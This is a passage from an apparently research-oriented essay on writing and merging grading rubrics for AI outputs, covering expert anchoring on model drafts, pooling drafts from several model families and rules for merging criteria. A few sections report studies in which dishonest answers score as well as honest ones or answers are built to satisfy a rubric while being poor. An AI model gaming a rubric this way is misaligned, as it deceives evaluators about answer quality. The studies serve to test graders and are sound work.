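A model's suggestions had a much larger effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers labelled quotes from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccination in New York. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw the model's suggested labels.

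On the New York quotes, unaided workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. Workers who saw the labels agreed with 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. The number of quotes labeled as coming from people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's labels.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as an answer key for GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but the assisted workers' labels were closer to them. Recall in a rubric benchmark could look high for the same reason if the reference rubrics began as model drafts and the experts kept much of what the model wrote.

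These workers were not specialists, and the labels were subjective enough that unaided people often disagreed. An expert who knows the right answer should be harder to sway. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a study by Choi and colleagues (2024) that is closer to rubric writing, because analysts had to produce an open-ended list of topics. Their lists differed depending on whether they had seen a model's version.

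The closest experiment on rubric writing, *iRULER* (2026), gave people one of three kinds of model feedback as they wrote rubrics, but it did not test whether they should write criteria before seeing a model's draft. Rubrics scored 86.3 on average when the feedback included explanations, 79.7 when it gave scores without explanations, and 78.4 when it was ordinary text. Explained feedback may therefore help people write better rubrics. However, a model scored the rubrics, so leaving out a requirement that the model also failed to identify would not have lowered a rubric's score.

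### What experts change in a drafted rubric

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for fixes to each software bug, one developer revised each draft, and another checked the revisions. The median revision was only 14% of the draft, but 44 of the 50 drafts needed some change. Such small edits could mean that the drafts were good or that the developers were anchored on them, so the kinds of edit are more informative than their size.

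| Kind of edit | Rubrics in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 39 |
| Rewording | 14 |
| Addition | 3 |

The developers concluded that the drafts were wordy rather than incomplete. They have a good case, because the model had access to the correct fix while drafting, and fixing one bug often involves few requirements. The editors also reviewed the drafts closely enough to remove unnecessary constraints from 31 rubrics and correct factual errors in nine.

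Their edits also made the rubrics more useful. A model judge accepted 93% of the valid fixes with the edited rubrics, but only 66% with the unedited drafts, mainly because the drafts required something too close to the known solution. Agreement between the judge and human raters rose from 0.38 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

But anchored editors would probably have left the same pattern of many deletions and three additions. Examining every line carefully would have helped them find needless constraints to delete, but they would have missed absent ones because they seldom asked what else the list needed.

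The judge's results cannot settle this question. A rubric with missing requirements should lead the judge to accept bad fixes, and human raters found that 35% of the fixes it accepted with the edited rubrics were invalid. But the raters used the same rubrics, so they could also have overlooked any requirement that a rubric left out.

One gap that came to light was whether a fix may include unnecessary changes. This question was behind nine of the 34 fixes that the raters initially disagreed about and nine of the judge's 25 errors. The developers now propose a general rule against unnecessary changes. Yet they also give "changes must be minimal", a useful requirement that the model had included, as an example of a constraint that the expert editors deleted as superfluous.

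A fairer test would be to have other developers list the requirements for the same bugs without seeing the drafts. If their lists contained many valid requirements that the edited rubrics lacked, that would suggest anchoring; otherwise, the drafts were probably good. Good drafts seem the more likely explanation for these bugs, because the model had the solution when it wrote them. That explanation is much weaker for medical or legal questions with no known correct answer to draft from.

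### The case against writing first

Experts who commit to an answer may then ignore good advice. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's assessment, which was 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Yet the AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with about 90% for the radiologists. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in other research, where people who answer first rely less on wrong advice, but experts in particular then make too little use of correct advice.

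This problem may be smaller with rubrics. A radiologist has to reverse an earlier answer to accept the tool's advice, whereas the pharmacist can add the model's criterion about plain language without changing her own six. But she could still reject a useful criterion too quickly just because she had not thought of it herself.

The rule for accepting suggestions could therefore matter a lot. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. It upheld 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. People may be less sensitive to such wording, but a team should still agree on its rule before anyone compares the lists. One reasonable rule is to keep a model's criterion unless the expert can describe a fully adequate answer that would fail it.

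Unaided experts also forget things and disagree. In the patch study, before the developers tested any drafts, three of them each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and used them to judge the same 52 fixes. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.31. They differed over the cause of a bug, unnecessary changes, and requirements beyond making the code work. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

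One expert's list is therefore a poor standard on its own, and reviewers in ProfBench also found fault with many of the criteria that experts wrote unaided. These results are a reason to keep the model's draft in the procedure, since it can include criteria the expert forgot.

How the model's draft is added to the rubric also matters. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, having a model expand the wording of expert criteria reduced agreement between human and model graders by 15–20%. Adding short, concrete examples to the criteria improved agreement by a few per cent. The model should therefore propose separate criteria rather than change the expert's wording.

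A final objection is that starting from a draft saves time, but the evidence from other kinds of writing is mixed. Drafts cut the time clinicians took to answer patients by about 7%, or 20 seconds per message, in New York University research described in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and found that physicians may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing one themselves.

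Suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster either. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered first. A list of 30 criteria takes much longer to write than a yes-or-no answer, so independent drafting may add more time than these results suggest.

### A second expert and prompts by category

A second expert may remember what the first forgot, but should also write a list before seeing anyone else's, since another person's list can anchor them just as a model's can. The two annotators in RubricBench worked this way. In the patch study, by contrast, the second developer confirmed the first one's edits and the reasons for them, which directs attention to what has changed. Two people with the same training may also share gaps, so a pharmacist and a cardiologist would probably make a better pair than two pharmacists.

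A cheaper option is to have the expert work through a few category headings after locking the first list. For a question about medicines, these might be other drugs, existing conditions, tests, warning signs and what to do when the course ends. The heading "other drugs" would make most pharmacists think of simvastatin.

The headings replace a vague question about what is missing with several specific ones, much as the lists of facts did for the model judges. But a short list may not be enough. Fox and colleagues tested one judge that used a checklist of about 25 items drawn from each transcript, and it rated the note with the omission lower in only 65% of pairs, again counting ties as half.

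The headings should come from professional guidelines or records of past mistakes, because headings supplied by the drafting model may have the same gaps as its rubric. The expert should see the headings only after locking the first list, and should record which criteria they prompted, so that the unprompted list can still be compared with the model's.

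## Do drafts from different model families cover more than one model's draft?

They probably do, but the measured gains are small. No published study seems to have tested whether those gains come from using different families or from using more drafts.

The argument for pooling drafts is that models from different developers tend to miss partly different criteria. One developer's training data may cover drug interactions more thoroughly, and another may have trained its models to stress follow-up tests. Suppose models from three developers each draft a rubric for the warfarin question, which needs the eight criteria in the pharmacist's final version.

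| Needed criterion | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin strengthens warfarin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic | | Yes | |
| Signs of bleeding that need urgent care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not stop warfarin without medical advice | Yes | | Yes |
| Stop simvastatin during the course | | | Yes |
| Report muscle pain or dark urine at once | | | |
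| Language a layperson can follow | Yes | Yes | |
| When to restart simvastatin | | | |

Each draft covers four of the eight criteria, and the merged list covers six. A developer who used only family A's draft would have missed the clotting test and the simvastatin warning, each of which appears in only one other draft. None of the three drafts includes the remaining two criteria.

### A different family or another draft?

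When a model includes a requirement in only some of its drafts, asking it for another draft will often recover the requirement. A requirement that the model almost never includes has to come from another author.

Let qᵢ be the probability that a draft from model family i omits a given requirement. If drafts are independent, three drafts from family 1 all omit it with probability q₁³, while three drafts from different families all omit it with probability q₁q₂q₃.

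Suppose family B includes the clotting test in 60% of its drafts and family C includes the simvastatin warning in 60%. In every other case, a family includes the requirement only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of three drafts contains each requirement is then:

| Source of the three drafts | Clotting test | Simvastatin warning |
|---|---|---|
| Family A only | 14% | 14% |
| Family B only | 94% | 14% |
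| Family C only | 14% | 94% |
| One draft from each | 64% | 64% |

The mixed set does best on average here because B and C are strong on different requirements. If C were strong on both, three drafts from C would find each requirement 94% of the time, and replacing two of those drafts with A's and B's would make the rubric worse.

This holds more generally. For any requirement,

q₁q₂q₃ ≤ (q₁³ + q₂³ + q₃³) / 3

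The left side is the mixed set's chance of missing the requirement, and the right side is the average chance for the three single-family sets. Mixing therefore does at least as well as picking a family at random, but it can do worse than picking the best one. The two sides are equal when all the families omit the requirement equally often, so the benefit depends on how much their omission rates differ.

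### The RubricHub pipeline

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used several families to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The team, at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities, automated the whole process:

1. **Drafting.** A model receives the question, a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, such as covering unstated requirements and testing one thing per criterion. It writes 3 to 25 weighted criteria. Li and colleagues found that drafts based on the question alone often become generic.
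2. **Pooling.** Models from different developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each draft a rubric for the same question.
3. **Consolidation.** A model merges the drafts. Its instructions allow it to combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing.
4. **Harder criteria.** A model compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that separate them. A general check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case efficiently.

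The finished rubrics for medicine and writing have more than 30 criteria on average.

To see what each component contributed, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline. They tested the resulting models on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, with a simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
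| Adding principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding pooling and consolidation | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Pooling added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 1.5 on LLMEval-Med. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the gain there is some evidence that the pooled criteria reward what physicians value. Li and colleagues also claim that the merged rubric eliminates the bias of any single source, but these results cannot establish that.

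The gains are small enough to be noise, and the comparison has only one score per version, with no error bars. Elsewhere in the paper, changing only the grader moved the LLMEval-Med score by 1.8 points. Li and colleagues also report two LLMEval-Med scores, 79.5 and 75.3, for what appears to be the same training set-up.

Even if the gains are real, they may not come from using different families. Pooling also increased the number of drafts and probably the number of criteria, so a second and third draft from GPT-5.1 might have helped as much. Li and colleagues also added the components one after another, so they measured the effect of pooling only on drafts that already had principles and a reference answer. Without these, pooling might contribute more or less.

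The policy's score is also an indirect measure of coverage. A longer rubric can improve training without filling any gap, because more criteria make finer distinctions between answers. Pooling could also add a vital criterion, such as the simvastatin warning, yet hardly change the average score over many conversations. Comparing the drafts with expert rubrics before and after pooling would have measured coverage more directly.

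The reference answer may also make the drafts more alike. The drafting prompt instructs the model to treat the reference answer as "authoritative context" and to cover everything needed to recreate its strengths. If the answer omits simvastatin, GPT-5.1 and Gemini may both omit it too. The prompt also calls for unstated safety requirements, so a model could still add a warning about it. But a developer who wants the drafts to have different gaps should probably have each family draft from the question alone first, or at least give each a different reference answer.

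Pooling does not prevent underspecified criteria either. In one published RubricHub example, a patient who has had ankle surgery asks why his foot turns red when he puts it on the floor. One criterion awards 10 points for listing urgent warning signs "such as" severe pain, calf tenderness and fever. Under the grader's instructions, an answer need not include every example after "such as", so a reply could earn all 10 points without mentioning calf tenderness, which can be a sign of a blood clot.

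Li and colleagues report a much larger improvement from replacing the rubrics published by Gunjal and colleagues with RubricHub's. With the same medical questions, the HealthBench score after training rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But the whole procedure changed, including the generators, which were much newer, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

### Differences within one family

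Models write different criteria whether they come from different families or the same one. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found this in *Learning to Judge*, where they asked five models to write criteria for conversation, summarising and instruction-following tasks. On one set of summaries, four of GPT-4o's five distinct criteria matched a human criterion, compared with two of five for GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer. Llama and Mixtral, from two other developers, each matched two of three. These were older models writing one short rubric per dataset, and Siro and colleagues did not measure how much the models' lists covered when combined.

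Even repeated drafts from one generator can differ a lot. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three rubrics generated independently for each coding task. The average length stayed close to 10.4 criteria, but the criteria themselves differed. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric.

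Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, found similar variation on questions that cannot be answered from the supplied evidence. They had Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 such questions and checked whether a dishonest answer could score at least as well as an honest one. On 27 of the questions, a dishonest answer could match or beat an honest one under some of the six rubrics but not others.

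Another draft from the same model can therefore contain new criteria, though these may not improve the rubric. *Rubricon* measured how closely generated and expert rubrics agreed when ranking the same answers. The correlation was 0.364 for one selected GPT-5.1 draft with about 21 criteria, and 0.402 for five pooled drafts with 103 criteria in total. Most of that gain may come from averaging out errors rather than filling gaps. When the pipeline added only the criteria that the selected draft lacked, about three from the other four drafts, the correlation barely changed, at 0.362.

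Zhang and colleagues likewise found no benefit from increasing the number of GPT-4o-mini rubrics from four to 32. Repeated drafting may help in some settings but not others, so comparing drafts from three families with a single draft does not show how much of any gain comes from using different families.

### Several roles for one model

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included a control for repetition, but it varied the role given to one model rather than the model family. The model drafts criteria five times, as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The method then pools the lists and removes only exact duplicates.

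In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The ordinary rubric rewards listing all the companies, while the pooled rubric rewards acknowledging that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

Fu and colleagues tested the rubrics on two benchmarks in which a judge has to prefer correct or better answers to worse ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, writing and applying the rubrics, the accuracies were:

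| Rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| One role, lowest to highest | 33.0–37.8% | 36.2–44.8% |
| Five ordinary drafts | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Five ordinary drafts did slightly better than one, but five drafts from different roles did much better. On RewardBench-2, each role's draft did worse on its own than the ordinary draft, so the advantage came from combining the roles. This is good evidence that lists with different emphases can complement each other, although Fu and colleagues ran this control only with a very small model.

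The training results are less encouraging on missing medical facts. A policy trained with five-role rubrics scored 32.1 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, compared with 28.7 for one trained with ordinary single drafts. Most of the improvement was in communication quality, which rose from 43.0 to 55.1, and in following instructions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 25.8 to 24.3, and completeness from 19.5 to 18.7. The extra roles seem to have improved the policy's explanations but not the completeness of its medical content. This test also had no control with five ordinary drafts.

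Fu and colleagues also tested how easily a poor answer could pass each kind of rubric:

1. Qwen2.5-3B wrote an ordinary rubric and a five-role rubric for each of 400 prompts.
2. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while being as poor as possible on anything the rubric did not check.
3. GPT-4o rated the overall quality of the answers from 0 to 10.

If a rubric covers most of what matters, an answer that satisfies it should be fairly good even when the writer is trying to make it bad. A low rating for such an answer therefore suggests that the rubric has gaps. Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary rubrics are vulnerable to deliberately bad answers because the rubrics omit whole dimensions of quality.

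The test comes closer to measuring coverage than preference accuracy does, but it has several weaknesses. The procedure does not separately check whether the answers satisfied every criterion. Five-role rubrics are also longer, and length alone makes it harder for a poor answer to satisfy them. Fu and colleagues did not include five ordinary drafts in this test for comparison. GPT-4o both wrote and rated the answers. If it lacked information about the simvastatin interaction, it would neither exploit the missing warning nor lower the rating for it.

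Giving one model different roles and using models from different families probably fill different gaps. Telling a model to answer as a pharmacist may prompt it to mention a drug interaction that it has learned about but would otherwise leave out. If it has not learned about the interaction, a role won't help, but a model from another developer might. Roles are simpler because they need only one supplier, and other ways of varying one model's search can also help. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) found that each new way of searching legal documents raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, while more drafts of the same kind raised it by at most 1.5 points.

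### A comparison at equal cost

To isolate the effect of family, a study would compare several drafts from one model with the same number from different families. With three families and three drafts per rubric, it would need four conditions: three drafts from A, three from B, three from C, and one from each. Several details would have to be the same in all four:

- **Inputs.** Every model should get the same prompt and no shared reference answer.
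- **Merging.** The same method should combine the drafts, with the same limit on the length of the final rubric. Otherwise the mixed set might do better just because it has more criteria.
- **Cost.** Equal numbers of drafts can have very different prices. If one model costs a tenth as much as another, the study should also test what ten of its drafts would cover.
- **Reference.** Experts should write their criteria before seeing any draft, and the study should measure recall against these lists with a strict matching rule.

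Researchers should compare the mixed set with the best single family as well as the average one, since a developer can choose which model to repeat. They should pick the best family on a separate set of tasks, because if they picked it from the final results, luck could make it look better than it is.

No published study seems to have made this comparison for rubrics. The nearest equivalent is *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), which measured how much of the range of human responses language models can cover on three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counted as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning. A program judged closeness by turning the texts into points in space and measuring the distances between them.

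The team used five open models from three developers, each at a low and a high temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), for a total of ten configurations. They then compared sets of outputs from single configurations with an equally large set divided among all ten.

| Task | Average configuration | Best configuration | Mix of all ten | Same number of human responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
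| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 62.2% | 56.1% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 38.6% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 89.4% |
| Fan fiction | 46.7% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 88.5% |

The mix beat the average configuration on all three tasks, as expected from the inequality above. It beat the best configuration only on the unrelated-words task, by one percentage point. On this evidence, mixing models mainly protects against choosing a poor one.

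The average is low partly because half of the configurations used the low temperature, which made their outputs repetitive. The high-temperature configurations alone averaged 49.5%, 55.2% and 53.4%. The mix still did clearly better than these on the first two tasks but was only one point ahead on fan fiction.

Yang and colleagues' results may not carry over to rubrics. They used 500 to 2,000 outputs per task from fairly small models, while a developer would pool perhaps three to five drafts from much stronger ones. With so few drafts, chance omissions matter more, and drawing more drafts from the best model might recover many of them. Writing a rubric also depends on knowledge that some families may have and others lack, which matters less for a task like listing uses for a rope.

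Yang and colleagues also pooled the outputs of all ten configurations, giving the models ten times as many attempts as the people. The 20,000 model-written uses for a rope still covered 16% fewer of the human responses than 2,000 ideas from other people did.

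## How should several drafts be merged into one rubric?

Whoever merges the drafts should keep every criterion that appears in only one of them until an expert has judged it. Otherwise, merging tends to delete the rare criteria that were the reason for asking several models.

Teams mostly merge drafts in one of four ways. They keep every distinct criterion (the union), keep only the criteria that most drafts share, let a model consolidate the drafts, or let an expert decide.

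### One pool under different rules

In the earlier warfarin example, the three drafts from model families A, B and C together cover six of the eight needed criteria. Suppose they also contain three criteria that the rubric should not have.

| Criterion | Drafts that contain it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin strengthens warfarin | A, B, C | Yes |
| Signs of bleeding that need urgent care | A, B, C | Yes |
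| Do not stop warfarin without medical advice | A, C | Yes |
| Language a layperson can follow | A, B | Yes |
| Blood clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic | B | Yes |
| Stop simvastatin during the course | C | Yes |
| Opens with a friendly sentence | A, B | No |
| Explains how clarithromycin kills bacteria | A | No |
| Stop warfarin until the course ends | B | No, it is dangerous |

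The rules give very different rubrics:

| Rule | Criteria kept | Needed criteria kept, out of 8 | Keeps the simvastatin warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| At least two drafts agree | 5 | 4 | No |
| All three drafts agree | 2 | 2 | No |
| A pharmacist judges each line | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Majority voting keeps four needed criteria, no more than each draft already had. It drops the simvastatin warning because only family C's draft included it. The union keeps the warning, but it also rewards both telling the patient to stop warfarin and telling him not to. A consolidating model could produce any of these results, depending on what it drops.

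A little probability shows when voting helps. If each of three independent drafts contains a criterion with probability p, the merged rubric contains it with these probabilities:

- union: 1 − (1 − p)³
- majority: 3p² − 2p³
- unanimity: p³

| Chance that one draft contains it | Union | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

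A majority vote is more likely than a single draft to keep criteria that models usually include, and less likely to keep those they usually omit. A mistake that each model makes a fifth of the time gets into the union of their drafts about half the time, but passes a majority vote only a tenth of the time. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the rare criteria in a pool are mostly errors or mostly good ideas.

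*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does use the majority rule. Several models drafted criteria for questions about images, and the merging prompt keeps the criteria that most drafts agree on. Many of these questions have a definite answer, so losing a rare criterion may matter less than it does in medicine.

Experts can instead vote on each criterion after reading it, which shows how many of them accept it rather than how many drafters thought of it. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three medical experts mark each candidate criterion "keep" or "delete", and it stays if at least two mark it "keep". All three could vote to keep the simvastatin warning even though only one draft included it.

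"Consensus" can also mean agreement among graders. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) kept a criterion only if three grader models agreed on the verdict for each of the ten reports for a question, which left 3,687 of 14,450 criteria. This selects criteria that models grade consistently, but it does not show whether they matter. A further filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met, some of which may have been essential requirements that training should still reward.

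### The union becomes too long

Combining all the drafts keeps every criterion, but the rubric quickly gets long. In *Rubricon*, the pool of five drafts had 103 criteria, yet it agreed less well with expert rankings (0.402) than a rubric of about 32 criteria that the pipeline built by adding and pruning (0.428). So someone usually has to select criteria from the pool, and Karkehabadi and colleagues found in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (November 2026) that selecting them was harder than collecting them.

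They took 20 due diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, an open benchmark of legal work. In due diligence, lawyers search a company's documents for problems before a deal. They used 16 tasks to develop the method and held out four for testing. Each test task had 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. One test task was to write a memo on a supplier, and its rubric required the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

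OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generated candidate criteria in five ways:

- proposing criteria freely, in four separate runs
- going through the contract provisions
- following people, companies and other entities across documents
- checking whether the memo should reflect each stated fact
- returning to existing candidates to restore missing figures, dates and provision numbers

After deduplication, each pool held 336 to 478 candidates. The pools' recall against the expert rubrics averaged 0.876. A single call to the same model also did fairly well, with a recall of 0.782 averaged over the three types of task, compared with 0.872 for the pools.

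The team then ranked the candidates without using the expert rubric. Each candidate's score was its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool:

s(c) = (1/5) Σ cos(c, c′)

Here cos measures how close two criteria are in meaning and is near 1 for two wordings of the same requirement. Karkehabadi and colleagues call the score semantic recurrence because a requirement that recurs in many wordings scores highly.

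Suppose a pool contains six wordings of the criterion about clarithromycin and warfarin, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others, so all six score 0.9. The simvastatin warning appears once, and its nearest neighbours are other drug criteria with a similarity of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A rubric with room for six criteria would then contain the same requirement six times. Because the method scores each candidate separately, a candidate's score does not fall when the rubric already covers the point. This makes the method worse than a majority vote, which would count the repeated requirement once.

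For comparison, the team also chose criteria using the expert rubric. At each step, a program picked the candidate that covered the most expert criteria not yet covered.

| Criteria chosen | Recall, ranked by recurrence | Recall, chosen with the expert rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

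The top 60 criteria by recurrence, about as many as in the expert rubrics, covered only 34.9% of what the experts wanted. A perfect selector could recover another 52.7 percentage points from the pool, but a developer without a reference rubric has no such selector. An expert choosing from the pool would probably do better than the recurrence ranking and worse than a perfect selector.

Asking a model to choose among the candidates lowered F1 by 0.098, whether it pruned them one at a time or picked one representative from each group of similar candidates. Both methods removed useful rare criteria. Discarding the 30% of candidates with the lowest recurrence scores raised F1 by 0.066, so recurrence is somewhat useful for removing noise, though not for choosing a short list.

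The gains in recall came mainly from searching in new ways. Going through contract provisions added 10 points, following entities added 9 and starting from stated facts added 6. Generating more candidates in the existing ways barely raised recall and lowered F1 by 0.07. Karkehabadi and colleagues also combined the pools with the single-call rubrics on the two tasks with complete outputs from both. Recall rose to 0.934, compared with 0.895 for the pools alone and 0.829 for the single calls alone, because each single-call draft contained requirements that the hundreds of candidates in the pools had missed.

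The same model generated all the candidates, wrote the baseline and decided which criteria matched, so the study tests varied ways of searching with a single model. Its results do not show that using different model families helps.

The recall figures may also be too high, since no person checked the matches. The best 30 candidates covered about 50 expert criteria per task on average, so one candidate often counted as a match for more than one criterion. The team also developed its method, including 119 templates for common calculations, from the expert rubrics of the 16 development tasks, so recall might be lower in a field without such rubrics.

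The warfarin question would also be harder because it comes with no documents to search. On one development task, the team traced 20% of the remaining misses to knowledge that was not in the documents, so reading them in a new way would not supply it.

### The case for consensus

A selector that favours agreement loses rare criteria, but it may also remove bad ones. The best evidence for this comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, published in August. The team, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, built rubrics for 5,166 questions, most of them medical:

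1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote 20 to 30 criteria from the question and any available reference answer.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a fourth developer, removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning.
3. The team kept a group only if all three generators had contributed to it. Where the generators had marked whether the reference answer covered the point, their marks also had to agree.
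4. The reviewing model kept, reworded or excluded one criterion from each group.
5. Each final rubric had at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

Two medical experts then compared these rubrics with criteria from single generators. For each of 17 questions, they rated one list of each kind without knowing where either came from. The two lists had the same length and the same proportion of points that the reference answer covered. In total, the experts rated 272 criteria, 136 from each kind of list.

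| Criteria that passed | Single generator (expert A / expert B) | Consensus (expert A / expert B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant | 86.8% / 86.0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Medically valid | 98.5% / 98.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Test one requirement only | 88.2% / 89.0% | 83.1% / 86.0% |
| Do not repeat another criterion | 97.8% / 93.4% | 95.6% / 90.4% |
| All four | 76.5% / 72.8% | 79.4% / 78.7% |

Only the difference in relevance was statistically clear. That advantage matters because irrelevant criteria reward padding. But the ratings covered only the criteria on a list, so they could not show which criteria requiring unanimity had removed.

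The training results also favour consensus, with one large exception. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on the same questions with each set of criteria:

| Source of the criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
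| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| Consensus | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |

The consensus criteria beat the best single generator by 6.7 points on HealthBench-Hard, but the policy became much worse at following instructions. Two further changes to the training method raised the HealthBench-Hard score to 39.0. One gave wrong statements a negative score, and the other had a judge compare answers when all eight in a group received the same reward.

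The tie-breaking change also raised the IFEval score from 44.4 to 74.7, although it affected only 90 of 15,456 groups of answers. Either a few updates mattered a great deal, or scores vary widely between training runs. It's hard to tell which with only one run per method, and the advantage on HealthBench-Hard may also be partly luck.

Consensus may also have worked because the policy was weak and still had many common requirements to learn. The rare criteria would matter more for a stronger policy.

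The study does not show that unanimity is better than the union, because the team did not train a policy on the union of the three lists. The reviewing model also checked and reworded the consensus criteria, which may explain part of the gains. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity can exclude useful criteria found by only one or two models, and that all three models may share an error.

### Letting a model consolidate the drafts

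A model can merge hundreds of criteria cheaply, and Li and colleagues used one for this in RubricHub. However, the model may drop criteria that appear in only a few drafts, even when it isn't told to decide by majority vote.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for answers instead of rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions. In one version, Grok 4.6 combined the three answers directly, and in the other it first analysed them and then wrote from its analysis. A grader checked which of the benchmark's rubric criteria the combined answers still met.

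| Original answers that met the criterion | Combined directly | Combined after an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 43.7% | 51.1% |

About half of what only one model had contributed was lost, even though the instructions for the analysis stated that agreement does not establish truth. Some of this loss may be grading noise, because a criterion that only one answer met is more likely to be a borderline case. Lists are also easier to merge than essays. Still, if rubric merging worked similarly, the simvastatin warning would have about an even chance of surviving.

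Models also have trouble deciding which criteria are duplicates. *Rubricon* tried using several model calls to flag them. Removing every criterion that any call flagged deleted distinct criteria, while removing only those that all the calls flagged left duplicates behind.

Fu and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. They argue that using a model to merge criteria can add that model's own bias, and that repetition across roles may be a sign that a criterion is important. In their tests, merging with a model did worse than exact matching for every model they tried.

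However, leaving near-duplicates in place gives extra weight to the obvious requirements, which a strong policy probably meets already. The warfarin drafts contain 16 entries in total. If all of them are kept with equal weight, the point about clarithromycin and warfarin counts for 3/16 of the score, while the simvastatin warning counts for 1/16, compared with 1/9 after merging.

A model may change what the criteria mean even when it keeps every requirement. This may have happened in *ResearchRubrics*, which found that agreement fell after a model expanded expert criteria. The test used 303 reports that AI research assistants had written and nine people had graded.

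The paper puts the loss in agreement at 15–20%, and its scores show drops of 15 to 22 points. For reports from Google's assistant, for example, F1 averaged over the possible verdicts fell from 0.760 to 0.564. The paper suggests that rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

Merging carries the same risk whenever a model writes one new criterion to replace several old ones. For example, it might combine "blood clotting test within days" and "advises monitoring" into "recommends appropriate monitoring during treatment". The new criterion seems complete, but a reply that recommends only blood pressure checks would now pass. The experiment did not test merging, and a model that copies one of the original wordings should do less damage than one told to elaborate.

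Agreement between graders would not reveal the damage. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model edit the parts of rubrics on which several model judges disagreed. The edits increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

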